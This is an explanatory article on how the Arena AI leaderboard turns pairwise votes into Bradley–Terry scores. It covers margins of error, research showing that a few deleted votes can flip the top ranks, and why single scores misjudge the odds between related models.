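# Crowdsourced pairwise AI leaderboards: what they reward and how labs optimise toward them

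## How votes become a ranking

A crowdsourced pairwise leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models based on side-by-side comparisons. A website visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer. The operator turns many thousands of these choices into one score per model and sorts the models by score. The largest such leaderboard is Arena. LMSYS, a research collective with roots at the University of California, Berkeley, opened it in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It was renamed LMArena in 2024 and Arena in January 2026.

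Most tests of language models at the time were fixed lists of questions with known answers. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the platform's founding paper, gives two main objections to such tests. The questions find their way into training data, so a model may have seen them before, and for many requests nobody can write down a single right answer. Votes on fresh requests avoid both problems. The launch announcement, also titled *Chatbot Arena* (LMSYS, 2023), says the ranking should cover many models without testing every possible pair, place a new model after relatively few trials, and put all the models in a single order. Chess federations had long wanted much the same for ranking players, and LMSYS borrowed their method.

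### One battle

Arena calls a single comparison a battle. A visitor types a prompt into an empty box, and the platform sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side. Chiang and colleagues left the box empty so that people would enter whatever they really wanted to ask. The visitor can vote for either answer (a decisive vote) or choose "tie" or "both are bad". Anyone who cannot decide may keep chatting with the same two models before voting. Arena shows the models' names immediately after the vote and counts only votes cast before the names appear. Because a model may reveal its identity by mentioning its name or its maker, a keyword filter removes conversations containing such words.

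By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had collected 243,000 battles from about 90,000 people, so the average participant had voted fewer than three times. The conversations were short, averaging 1.3 exchanges, with prompts of 95 tokens (word fragments) and answers of 269. English made up 77% of the conversations and Chinese 5%.

The ranking uses very little of the information from a battle. LMArena publishes its ranking software as Arena-Rank, and its shortest example program reads three columns of data: the first model, the second model and the winner. The table leaves out the prompt, the answers and the voter's reason, so a vote for a correct answer looks the same as a vote for one that was pleasant to read. The basic method does not account for length or formatting, but Arena's standard text ranking now does.

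### The Bradley–Terry model

The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo found a way to turn tournament wins and losses into scores in 1929, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised the same solution in 1952. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which every competitor has a positive number called its strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of their strengths. For example, a competitor of strength 2 beats one of strength 1 two times in three.

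It is more convenient to work with the logarithm of the strength, which is the competitor's score. Write a and b for the scores of A and B, and p for the probability that A wins. Then

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = a − b

The statistical model is a single equation, ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b, where p is the probability that A wins and a and b are the scores of A and B. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a win for A, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Solving for p gives p = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

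The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction. The zero point is therefore a convention, and Chiang and colleagues fix it by setting one model's score to 0. A score is informative only when compared with another score from the same fit.

To find the scores, the software uses maximum likelihood. Take any trial set of scores. The formula then assigns a probability to each recorded vote, and the product of all these probabilities is the likelihood of the data under those scores. The software looks for the set that makes the likelihood as large as possible. In practice it works with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum over battles:

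log-likelihood = Σ [ h · ln p + (1 − h) · ln(1 − p) ]

Here h is 1 if A won the battle, 0 if B won, and ½ if they tied. This is what LMSYS meant when it adopted this method and said that a tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

With two models and no ties, the fitted win probability equals the observed win rate. If A wins 64 of 100 battles, the likelihood peaks at p = 0.64, and A's lead is ln(64/36), or about 0.575. With more models, the number of wins that the fitted scores predict for each model, added up over all its battles, equals the number it actually won.

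The method also predicts results for pairs of models that have never met. Suppose A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, which are odds of 16 to 9 in each case. Score differences add, so the odds multiply to 256 to 81, and A should beat C in 76% of battles. The ranking can therefore do without most of the possible pairings, provided that a chain of opponents links all the models. Fifty models form 1,225 pairs, each with its own win rate, and the Bradley–Terry model describes them all with 49 free numbers. But as Fang and colleagues point out, no set of scores can reproduce a game like rock–paper–scissors, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. The formula still produces a single order when the votes form a cycle like this.

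### Reading the points

Arena publishes scores on a scale that looks like a chess rating. It multiplies the raw scores by 400/ln 10, about 174, and adds a constant. On this scale a lead of D points corresponds to

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

so that 400 points mean odds of ten to one. For a 100-point lead the odds are 10 to the power of ¼, or 1.78 to one, which comes to 64% of decisive votes. A 4-point lead gives odds of 1.023 to one, or 50.6%. Out of a thousand people who chose between those two models, 506 would pick the higher-ranked one and 494 the other.

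The table also shows how many decisive votes the two models would need, counting only their direct matchups, for a typical result to be statistically distinguishable from an even split at the usual 95% level.

| Lead in points | Predicted share of decisive votes | Direct votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50.6% | about 29,000 |
| 20 | 52.9% | about 1,200 |
| 50 | 57.1% | about 180 |
| 100 | 64.0% | about 45 |

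Arena does not rely only on direct battles between two models, since battles against common opponents also help compare them. But the column roughly shows how quickly the number of battles needed grows as two models get closer in strength.

Counting a tie as half a win for each model narrows the gap between their scores. If A wins 49 of 100 votes, B wins 21 and 30 are ties, this method gives A 64 wins out of 100 and a fitted lead of 100 rating points. Without the ties, A has 70% of the decisive votes and a lead of 147 rating points. The percentages in the table are therefore exact when scores come only from decisive votes. When the fit includes ties, they somewhat understate the higher-scoring model's share of decisive votes.

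### From Elo to a joint fit

Arena began with a different procedure for the same formula. Chess organisations have used the rating system of the physicist Arpad Elo for over sixty years, and it works one game at a time. Before a game, the formula above turns the two ratings into an expected result. Afterwards each player's rating moves in proportion to the surprise:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual result − expected result)

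The constant K sets how fast ratings change. With K at 32, a player rated 1,100 who beats a player rated 1,000 gains about 11.5 points, because the expected result was 0.64. If the higher-rated player lost, they would lose about 20.5 points. In either case, the opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. Elo's rule is thus an online version of the Bradley–Terry calculation. It adjusts two scores after each result, whereas the joint fit finds all the scores at once from the complete record.

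The first leaderboard, from the week of 24 April to 1 May 2023, ranked nine openly available models on 4,700 votes. LMSYS's own Vicuna-13B came first with a rating of 1,169, and a model from Stability AI came last with 858. With that gap, Vicuna is expected to win 86% of votes between the two.

Elo's rule gives late games more weight than early ones, which suits human players, who improve and decline, but suited Arena badly. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December update with the same main title as the launch post, described how much the ratings had wobbled. A small K steadied them but held back new models that deserved to rise. For a while the developers shuffled the votes into 1,000 random orders, ran Elo on each and combined the results. That steadied the scores, but the margins of error came out too wide. The developers then switched to fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes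 together, by then more than 130,000 on over 40 models. The order of the models hardly changed, but the margin of error improved and now shrank as a model collected votes.

Arena has computed the scores' margins of error in several ways. In 2023 it used the bootstrap, which draws a new set of votes at random from the old one, refits the scores, and repeats this many times to see how far each score moves. Chiang and colleagues preferred a formula called the sandwich estimator, which gave narrower intervals for large samples in their simulations. It also remains valid when the Bradley–Terry formula only approximates how people vote. Arena-Rank also uses a direct formula instead of the bootstrap, and reports 95% intervals. All of these intervals measure sampling noise, meaning how much the score might have differed with another draw of votes from the same public, so they would not widen if that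 public consistently rewarded the wrong thing.

Since November 2025 Arena has shown two ranks for each model. The raw rank is the model's position by score. The rank spread is the range from the best to the worst position that the score intervals allow. The best position is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above this model's interval. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval. If model A's interval is 1,494 to 1,506, model B's is 1,491 to 1,501 and model C's is 1,475 to 1,485, then A and B both have a spread of 1 to 2, and C is third. Arena treats A and B as tied, although A's raw rank is 1.

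### Where the chess analogy breaks

Arena chooses which models to pair for each vote. In the launch week, LMSYS at first favoured pairings it expected to be strong, and later drew pairs at random. Chiang and colleagues developed a rule that favours the pair whose next vote would most narrow the margins of error. Under the policy LMArena published in May 2025, a model had a sampling weight of 5 until it reached 3,000 votes and normally 1 after its release. The ten highest-scoring models had a weight of 3. After 3,000 decisive votes against well-measured opponents of similar strength, a model's score is accurate to within about 12 points either way, so a new model's 4-point lead at that stage is mostly noise.

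Chiang and colleagues divide each vote's term in the likelihood by the probability that the platform would serve that pair, which keeps the choice of pairs from distorting the scores. If one pair comes up ten times as often as another, each of its votes counts a tenth as much. The result estimates the scores from a round robin in which all pairs met equally often. If the Bradley–Terry formula were exactly true, this weighting would make no difference in the long run. Because the formula is an approximation, the scores depend to some degree on which models are in the pool and how the operator weights each pair.

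In an Arena battle, the voter sets the task and picks the winner by whatever standard he or she likes, whereas chess has a fixed task and rules that determine who won. An Arena score therefore averages over visitors' requests and tastes, neither of which the models control. Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters, which gives some reassurance about the judging but not about the mix of requests. A model still gets little credit for excelling at work that few visitors ask for.

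Finally, the joint fit relies on the models staying the same, which they mostly do. A released model with fixed weights (the numbers set during training) does not change from one battle to the next. But a company can alter a model that it runs on its own servers without notice. LMSYS at first pooled the votes for the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. When it separated them, the March version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152. People may have preferred the March version, but the voters might also have changed over the summer, and the March version had never faced the models that arrived after it was retired. To find out, LMSYS put the March version back into battles, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well.

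A chess player can raise their rating by playing better, but a lab can't improve a fixed model's score and has to enter another model instead. To rank higher, the lab can change how it trains the next model and choose which version it submits. Arena's policy lets labs test unreleased versions under code names first.

### What is at stake

The student project has become a large business. It moved to its own site in September 2024 because LMSYS judged it mature enough to stand alone, according to *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). Its founders set up a company in April 2025 and raised $100 million the next month. In September 2025 they began selling AI Evaluations, a service that measures customers' models with the help of Arena's visitors. The service's annualised revenue was $30 million in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M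 at $1.7B valuation* (2026). By late June it had passed $100 million. *$100M in eight months*, by chief executive Anastasios Angelopoulos, reports that Arena then had more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. In October the company raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

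Much of this money comes from the companies whose models Arena ranks. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*, says the customers are AI labs and other enterprises, which pay according to use and get detailed analyses of how their models perform with the public. Arena's founders anticipated this conflict of interest, and when they announced the company, LMArena promised that the leaderboard "will never be biased towards (or against) any provider" and argued that the business could not succeed without the public's trust. That argument has some force, since labs would have little reason to pay for a ranking nobody believed, but the promise still comes from an interested party.

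Outsiders can check part of this process. In the May 2025 policy, the company promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard, with the models' names, so that anyone could recompute the scores. This would expose errors or deliberate manipulation in the calculation, but not what happened before a model reached the public list, such as how many unreleased versions its maker had tried.

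Labs get data from Arena as well as a rank. The same policy lets a lab request the conversations involving its own models, and for an unreleased model the lab can receive a sample of up to 20% of the votes. This data is useful in post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial learning from general text and shape how it answers people. Post-training often uses a reward model, a second model that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and whose scores then steer the training of the first. Reward models usually fit the same Bradley–Terry likelihood as the leaderboard, but, as Fang and colleagues explain, they score a single answer to a single prompt, while Arena scores a model as a whole. Each battle provides the prompt, two answers and human choice needed to fit a reward model.

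## Two votes that changed first place: what the data can identify

In a public dataset of 57,477 Arena votes, OpenAI's GPT-4-1106-preview ranks first and its GPT-4-0125-preview ranks second. Removing two particular votes, 0.003% of the data, and refitting the scores reverses the order of the two models. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports this result and a method for finding such votes in any Bradley–Terry ranking. How worrying the result is depends on how well the full set of votes could separate the two models.

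### Finding the two votes

Trying every possible pair of votes would take about 1.65 billion refits. Searching larger sets this way is infeasible, since there are more than 10^194 ways to leave out 57 of the votes, according to MIT News in *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (2026). Huang and colleagues instead adapted a shortcut from earlier statistical work by Tamara Broderick, the paper's senior author. The shortcut estimates how far the gap between two models would move if one vote counted slightly less than the rest.

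Ignoring small knock-on effects on other models, the estimate for a model A is

change in A's score after deleting a vote ≈ (p − h) / I

As before, p is A's predicted chance of winning the battle and h is the result (1, ½ or 0). I, which statisticians call the information about A, is the sum of p(1 − p) over all of A's battles. The more battles A has had, the larger I is and the less any single vote matters. The full calculation also includes the knock-on effects.

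The program fits the scores once, computes this influence for every vote, and sorts the votes by how much they help the leader. It adds up the largest influences until the predicted lead falls to zero, then deletes those votes and fits the scores again exactly. The refit is necessary because the influence estimate is linear, while the scores respond nonlinearly to deleted votes. Any set of votes that passes the refit reverses the order, and anyone with the data can check it. The method can still miss votes that have a large effect together but little effect individually, so finding nothing doesn't prove the ranking is robust. On about 50,000 votes, the whole procedure took less than three minutes on a personal computer.

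### Two upset losses

Both of the deleted votes were losses for GPT-4-0125-preview. One voter had asked how to write Python classes that people can install with the packaging tool pip, and preferred the answer from Vicuna-13B, which breaks off before the end. The other was a computer science student looking for C++ projects to put on a CV. That voter preferred StripedHyena-Nous-7B, most of whose suggestions had little to do with C++. The two winners stood 22nd and 45th among 64 models. (The paper is inconsistent about which GPT-4 version began in first place, but deleting a model's losses can only raise its score, so it must have been the other one.)

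The formula explains why the search picked upsets. If GPT-4-0125-preview had a 90% chance of beating Vicuna, deleting its loss to Vicuna raises its score by 0.9/I, compared with only 0.5/I for deleting a loss to an equally strong model.

Huang and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to a newer model, GPT-5.1, which favoured the GPT-4 answer each time. Broderick told MIT News that such voters may have clicked the wrong button, stopped paying attention or not known which answer was better. Any of these is possible, but the search would find votes like these even in data with no mistakes. A model that wins 90% of its battles against weak opponents still loses 10%, and the method picks out the most surprising of those losses. The two votes were no more decisive than thousands of others that went the other way. The fit also doesn't use the text of the prompts or answers, so Huang and colleagues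 note that a different set of votes might have changed first place just as well.

The result mainly shows how small the lead was. Suppose GPT-4-0125-preview had 4,000 battles, with p(1 − p) averaging 0.2. Then I is 800, and deleting two losses in battles it had a 90% chance of winning raises its score by 1.8/800, or about 0.4 points on Arena's scale. If that was enough to take first place, the lead was less than half a point.

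In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the votes, refitted the scores, and repeated this 100 times. The leader kept first place in 77 of the trials. Random deletions of that size typically move a score difference by a tenth of its standard error (the typical size of its sampling error), so for the order to flip in the other 23 trials, the lead must have been only about 0.07 standard errors. A fresh sample of voters would have been almost as likely to reverse the order. Leaving out ties also changed the leader, to GPT-4-0125-preview, and it took nine deletions out of 39,716 votes to put that model second.

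Below first place, the number of deleted votes needed to change the ranking varies with the gaps between models. Deleting one vote was enough to swap the 10th and 11th models, but changing which models were in the top three took 29 deletions.

### Other rankings, and other changes to the votes

Huang and colleagues ran the test on nine datasets, two of them from sport. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) extended the method to reversing votes and adding new ones. The table gives the smallest number of changes that each group found enough to unseat the leader.

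| Dataset | Votes or games | Deletions (Huang and colleagues) | Deletions (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) | Reversals (Oyarhoseini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, human voters | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| Search Arena (models with web search) | 24,469 | 61 | – | – |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
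| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| MT-bench, AI judges | 2,400 | 40 | – | – |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| MT-bench, human experts | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

These counts are upper limits, because the search may have missed a smaller set. The two results for WebDev Arena, 18 and 179, suggest how far a search can overshoot the true minimum. Reversing a vote has roughly the same effect as deleting two, because it takes a win from one model and gives it to the other.

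Oyarhoseini and colleagues also found that nine extra battles could change the leader of the Arena dataset even if the higher-rated model won every one of them. The order at the top can therefore change without upsets or careless voters. Careless voting can't explain the basketball result either, because votes don't decide NBA games. In both cases, the top competitors are very close.

The full ranking is much more stable than first place. Oyarhoseini and colleagues measured its stability with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order as before minus the share in the opposite order. Reversing 30 carefully chosen votes lowered τ from 1 to about 0.985, while 30 random changes had almost no effect. The drop to 0.985 means that about 15 of the 2,016 pairs among the 64 models switched order.

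MT-bench stands out in the table because changing its leader took 2.7% of the data, nearly 800 times the share needed on Arena. Its questions are hand-written, many of them on reasoning and mathematics, and include a follow-up turn. The human judgments came from 58 expert-level raters, mostly graduate students. Huang and colleagues think the difference is probably due to the expert raters and the carefully built questions, which may produce clearer winners.

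The AI-judged versions of the two datasets cast some doubt on how much the raters explain this difference. With AI judges in place of people, Arena's leader still lost first place after nine deletions, while MT-bench's leader still kept it until 40 battles, or 1.7% of the data, were deleted. Replacing the raters mattered less than switching datasets. The datasets also contain different models, and MT-bench's leader was further ahead. Excluding ties, it won 63% of its battles against the runner-up, compared with 55% for Arena's leader.

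Huang and colleagues tested the effect of the gap by removing GPT-4-1106-preview from the Arena data. Changing first place then took 38 deleted votes. After they removed three more of the top five models, it took 63, or 0.1% of the votes. That is still a much smaller share than MT-bench required, but comparing percentages overstates MT-bench's advantage. The most influential model in the MT-bench data took part in 30% of all comparisons, while the most influential one on Arena took part in 6%. Deleting a given share of one model's results therefore removes about five times as large a share of the MT-bench dataset. Expert raters may well make MT-bench more robust, but these figures can't separate their effect from that of the gaps and the number of models.

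### What votes can pin down

A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the given kind would determine its value. The absolute level of an Arena score is not identifiable, because the predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Arena set the level by fixing the score of one reference model, called the anchor, in advance. When Huang and colleagues wrote, the anchor was Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, at 1,114 points.

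The choice of anchor never affects the order of the models, but it can affect the margins of error. Because the anchor's score is fixed, its sampling error shows up in the other models' scores. Fang and colleagues cite a recommendation to make all the scores sum to zero instead, which keeps the overall variance as low as possible.

The difference between two models' scores can be identified only if a chain of results connects them. If two football leagues never play each other, each can still rank its own teams. But adding 200 points to every team's score in one league would not change the prediction for any match within either league, so more seasons of these matches wouldn't show which league is stronger. Arena's comparison graph, the network of pairs that have met in battles, must also be connected, and retiring models makes it sparser.

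A single match between the leagues connects them but still doesn't produce usable scores. If the first league's team wins, every 100 points added to that whole league's scores makes the result more probable. The likelihood never reaches a peak, so the best-fitting gap between the leagues is infinite. Fang and colleagues give the general rule, which Ford proved in 1957. Unique, finite scores exist exactly when there is no way to split the competitors into two groups so that one group never beats the other. A new model that has won all ten of its battles is enough to violate this condition, and one loss or tie would fix that.

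Software can avoid infinite scores by penalising extreme values or by starting from a prior assumption about how widely the scores spread. The newcomer then gets a finite score, but that score depends largely on the penalty or prior.

Finite scores can also be almost useless. Suppose the champions of the two leagues play twice and win one match each. The fit gives them equal scores, but the 95% margin on the difference is about 480 points in either direction. Arena's problem at the top of the table is the width of the margin. Connection and finite scores are not a concern there, because each leading model has thousands of votes spread over many opponents.

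### What a four-point lead costs

The board for 9–15 November 2026 had two Google models at the top: Gemini 4 Carbon with 1,526 points and Gemini 4 Argon with 1,522, as IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report by a Chinese technology outlet, set out. To convert this lead to log-odds, multiply it by ln 10/400:

4 × 2.303 / 400 = 0.023

Suppose Arena tried to confirm the lead with direct battles alone. When two models are nearly equal, each decisive vote contributes p(1 − p) = ¼ to the information. After n votes the standard error of the log-odds is therefore 1/√(n/4), or 2/√n. A 95% test needs the lead to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero:

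1.96 × 2/√n = 0.023, so n ≈ 29,000

Even with 29,000 votes, a true four-point lead would pass the test only about half the time, because chance lowers the observed lead as often as it raises it. To give that lead an 80% chance of passing, Arena would need about 59,000 decisive votes between the same two models.

In the version of that board without ties, Arena listed 3,309 votes for Carbon, and those were against all of its opponents together.

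### Borrowing evidence from shared opponents

Votes against shared opponents also help, though less than direct votes. If A and B each have n votes against a shared opponent C, the squared errors add up to 4/n + 4/n, so those 2n votes are worth only n/2 direct ones. But models share many opponents, and each adds evidence. Twenty shared opponents, each with 500 votes against A and 500 against B, are worth 5,000 direct votes.

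If A and B are never compared directly, each needs about 58,000 decisive votes to establish a four-point lead, assuming the rest of the field is already well measured. Only two of the top ten models on the November board without ties had that many. Votes in lopsided battles add less information, in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is one side's chance of winning. When one side wins 90% of the time, this is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for evenly matched models, so each vote gives about a third as much information.

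The same arithmetic comes close to Arena's published margins. Counting ties, Carbon had 4,273 votes and a margin of ±10 points, and Argon had 20,779 votes and a margin of ±5. If the two errors are roughly independent, the margin on the difference is √(10² + 5²), or about 11 points, so Carbon's lead was 4 ± 11 points. Based on sampling noise alone, the odds that Carbon was really ahead were about three to one.

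Indirect evidence depends on the assumption that advantages add up. If A does unusually well against C in particular, adding A's lead over C to C's lead over B overstates A's strength against B, and votes can't always identify such pair-specific effects. Direct and indirect evidence differed for the two GPT-4 versions. GPT-4-0125-preview won 55% of the decisive votes in their direct battles, which alone would suggest a lead of 36 points, but over all opponents the two were practically level. The discrepancy could be chance or a real feature of the pairing.

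### Do the published margins already cover this?

Arena can reply that its intervals and rank spreads already disclose near-ties. This is a good answer for the two-vote swap, because a lead of 0.07 standard errors is well within any sensible interval, and a reader who checked the intervals would not have treated first place as settled. In November, Carbon and Argon both had a rank spread of 1 to 3.

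The current rule even leans towards caution in separating models. In the same week, Claude Opus 5.5 had 1,507 points with a margin of 6, so the top of its interval (1,513) was below the bottom of Carbon's (1,516). The 19-point gap between them would be significant in an ordinary test. But Arena counts two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, and these two were tied because Claude Opus 5.5's spread of 3 to 10 shared third place with Carbon's.

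Huang and colleagues also tested their method on interval-based ranks, using an earlier rule that let several models share first place. Deleting 29 votes from the Arena data brought another model into the group tied for first. The same change took 25 deletions on Search Arena and 125 on Vision Arena. Any rule with a cut-off produces borderline cases, and a model that can join the leading group after 29 deletions was very nearly in it already. The result therefore casts much more doubt on the exact membership of a tied group than on the intervals.

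Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a harder test, in which the lower model's whole interval must end up above the other's. For each dataset, they chose the neighbouring pair closest to meeting this condition. On the Arena data, that pair was the 22nd and 23rd models. Deleting two votes reversed their order, and deleting 19 made the reversal look statistically clear. Across the datasets, the harder test required on average about 13 times as many changes as reversing the order alone. But the interval formula assumes that nobody selected the votes by their outcome, and the search does select them that way, so an interval computed after the deletions no longer has its usual meaning. The ranking's sensitivity to a few votes would also help anyone trying to rig it with organised voting, especially where the scores are close.

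Even when nobody interferes, the published intervals are too narrow if many votes come from the same person or from similar people, a possibility Huang and colleagues point out. The intervals treat votes as independent draws from one public, but Arena learns less about the public from twenty votes by one visitor with firm tastes than from one vote each by twenty strangers.

Public summaries can emphasise a lead that is within the margin of error. IT之家 announced Carbon's powerful debut in first place in its headline, but explained in the article that Carbon and Argon were level within the margin of error. On 22 November, Arena (2026) summarised its own text ranking with the line "7 points above rank 2", a lead that was still within the error judged by the previous week's margins.

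## Votes between related models: where one score per model fails

More votes would shrink the margin of error on a narrow lead, but they would not help where the Bradley–Terry formula itself predicts the wrong odds. The formula gives each model a single score, and those scores determine the predicted odds for every pair. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) found that when two models are closely related, such as two versions of one model, the better one consistently wins more often than the scores predict.

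Meta's Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B are from the same generation but have about 70 billion and 8 billion weights. The larger model won 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes between them, whereas their results against shared opponents imply a win rate of 60.3%. These rates correspond to leads of 105 and 73 points on Arena's scale. The sampling error on the 64.7% figure is only about half a percentage point, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

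### Measuring decisiveness

Bakshi and colleagues analysed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before using any votes, they sorted the pairs of models by relationship, using public names and model cards. A version pair is one model at two dates, like the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. A size pair is two models of different sizes from one generation, like the two Llamas. A same-lab pair is two models from different generations by one company, and all other pairs count as unrelated.

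They then added a multiplier, k, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = k (a − b)

The multiplier k measures decisiveness, or how steeply the odds of winning rise with the gap between two scores. For unrelated pairs k is 1, which gives the ordinary formula. With k at 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and one of 70% becomes 76%. A separate multiplier for every pair would let the formula match almost any set of results, so the researchers allowed only three, one for each kind of relationship between models, and fitted them at the same time as the scores.

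The main analysis excludes ties and pairs with fewer than 50 decisive votes, leaving 1.14 million votes. A second check, which doesn't use the multipliers, takes each pair with at least three shared opponents and compares the log-odds in direct battles with the log-odds implied by the shared opponents. If the Bradley–Terry model were right, a line fitted to a plot of one against the other would have a slope of 1.

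| Relationship | Pairs | Multiplier (95% interval) | Slope of direct on indirect log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.28 |
| Sizes of one generation | 49 | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.23 |
| Same lab, different generation | 119 | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 1.10 |
| Unrelated | 2,465 | 1 (by definition) | 0.99 |

Votes are more decisive when the two models are more closely related. Related models also tend to have similar scores, but this does not explain the steeper slopes, because unrelated pairs with similar score gaps have slopes very close to 1.

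### Ties, timing and a second dataset

The size of the effect depends on how ties are counted. Voters called a tie in 44% of battles between versions and 43% of those between sizes, compared with 35% between unrelated models. When voters did choose a winner, though, near-copies produced more lopsided results. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the multipliers to 1.19 for versions, 1.10 for sizes and 1.06 for models from the same lab. When Bakshi and colleagues instead modelled ties as a separate outcome, they got 1.21, 1.23 and 1.13. All of these are above 1, but the 1.37 figure applies only to decisive votes.

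Timing does not appear to explain the effect. Many of a new model's early battles are against its predecessor, so if the voters or their requests changed over the following months, its direct and indirect results could differ for reasons unrelated to how similar the models are. But giving every model a separate score for each week left the multipliers almost unchanged, at 1.36, 1.23 and 1.13, and dropping each model's first four weeks raised the multiplier for versions to 1.64. Unrelated models that arrived within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99, so arriving together does not produce the effect.

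The result also held for English prompts alone, for coding prompts and for non-coding prompts, although the multiplier for sizes was only 1.12 on coding prompts. The evidence on versions comes from only 17 pairs in 12 model families. No single family accounts for the result for versions, since leaving out any one gives a multiplier between 1.34 and 1.43.

A newer Arena dataset, with 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025, gives weaker support. Its multipliers were 1.24 for versions, 1.15 for sizes and 1.17 for models from the same lab. Taken together, they differ significantly from 1 (p = 0.004). But with the main analysis's minimum of 50 votes per pair, each of the three intervals reaches or nearly reaches 1, and the one for versions runs from 0.97 to 2.37. The newer data are too sparse to show whether the size of the effect has changed.

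### Why near-copies are easy to tell apart

The economist Gérard Debreu described this problem in 1960, in a review of a book by the psychologist Duncan Luce. Luce had proposed that the odds between two options do not depend on the other options available, which amounts to giving each option a single score. Debreu's counterexample used two recordings of the same piece of music. Suppose one recording is clean and the other has a cough in a quiet passage. Listeners choose the clean recording over a quite different piece 51% of the time, and the flawed recording over that piece 49% of the time, because the choice depends mostly on which piece they like. One score per recording then predicts that the clean version beats the flawed one 52% of the time. But in a direct comparison only the cough differs, so nearly everyone picks the clean version.

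A model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927 expresses this mathematically. On any given occasion, an option's appeal is its score plus a random part, and the person picks the option with the higher total. If the random parts have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ, their difference has standard deviation

σ √( 2 (1 − ρ) )

When the correlation is high, most of the randomness cancels, so the higher-scoring model wins more reliably even if the scores are close. For example, two Llama models might share a tone that a voter dislikes. That dislike can make either of them lose to another company's model, but it affects both equally when they are compared with each other, so the vote depends on something else, such as a mistake in the smaller model's answer.

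If unrelated models have uncorrelated random parts, the multiplier is 1/√(1 − ρ). A multiplier of 1.37 then corresponds to a correlation ρ of 0.47, while 1.26 and 1.12 correspond to 0.37 and 0.20. Even unrelated models probably share some tendencies, so the true correlations are likely to be higher.

Bakshi and colleagues found signs of such correlation in PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated several models' answers to the same prompt. After adjustment for each model's average rating, the ratings of two versions of the same model correlated at 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models, though the 0.50 figure comes from only two pairs of versions. On Arena, votes were also more decisive when the two models' answers were worded more similarly. Similarity of wording accounted for nearly all of the family effect in the 2025 data, but in the 2024 data the family labels still added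 information.

Two-answer battles cannot test what happens when a near-copy of one option joins the choice. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with four AI judges, which made 138,400 choices among answers from eight models. The three-way choices paired two unrelated models with a third, which was either a relative of the first or an unrelated model of similar strength. The odds of a judge choosing the second model over the first were about 10% higher when the third was the relative. As Debreu's argument predicts, the relative took votes mostly from the first model.

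Most of that shift disappeared when the researchers compared choices within the same prompt, leaving about 3% with an interval that includes zero. Related models tend to do well and badly on the same prompts, and combining many prompts may create part of the effect. Pooling voters with different tastes could do the same. The Arena votes show that one score per model gives the wrong odds between related models, but not which of these causes matters most.

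### The loop rule

The Llama result is one instance of a general condition. If every model has one score, the log-odds along any loop of models must add up to zero, because each score enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

(a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a) = 0

Xing (2026) proves the converse in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*. If the log-odds sum to zero around every loop in a connected comparison graph, one score per model can match every pair exactly. The scores come from setting one model's score to 0 and adding the log-odds along a path from it to each other model. Any two paths to the same model form a loop, so both give that model the same score.

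The larger Llama's log-odds of beating the smaller one are 0.61 in direct votes, but average 0.42 when inferred through shared opponents. The average gap is 0.19, or 33 Arena points, whereas it would be zero if one score per model were enough.

In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), Jiang, Lim and colleagues showed how to measure such inconsistency across a whole dataset. Their method uses least squares to find the scores whose differences come closest to the observed log-odds. Subtracting those differences from the log-odds leaves a cyclic part, which no set of scores can represent. The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up to that of the data, and the cyclic part's share can be stated as a percentage.

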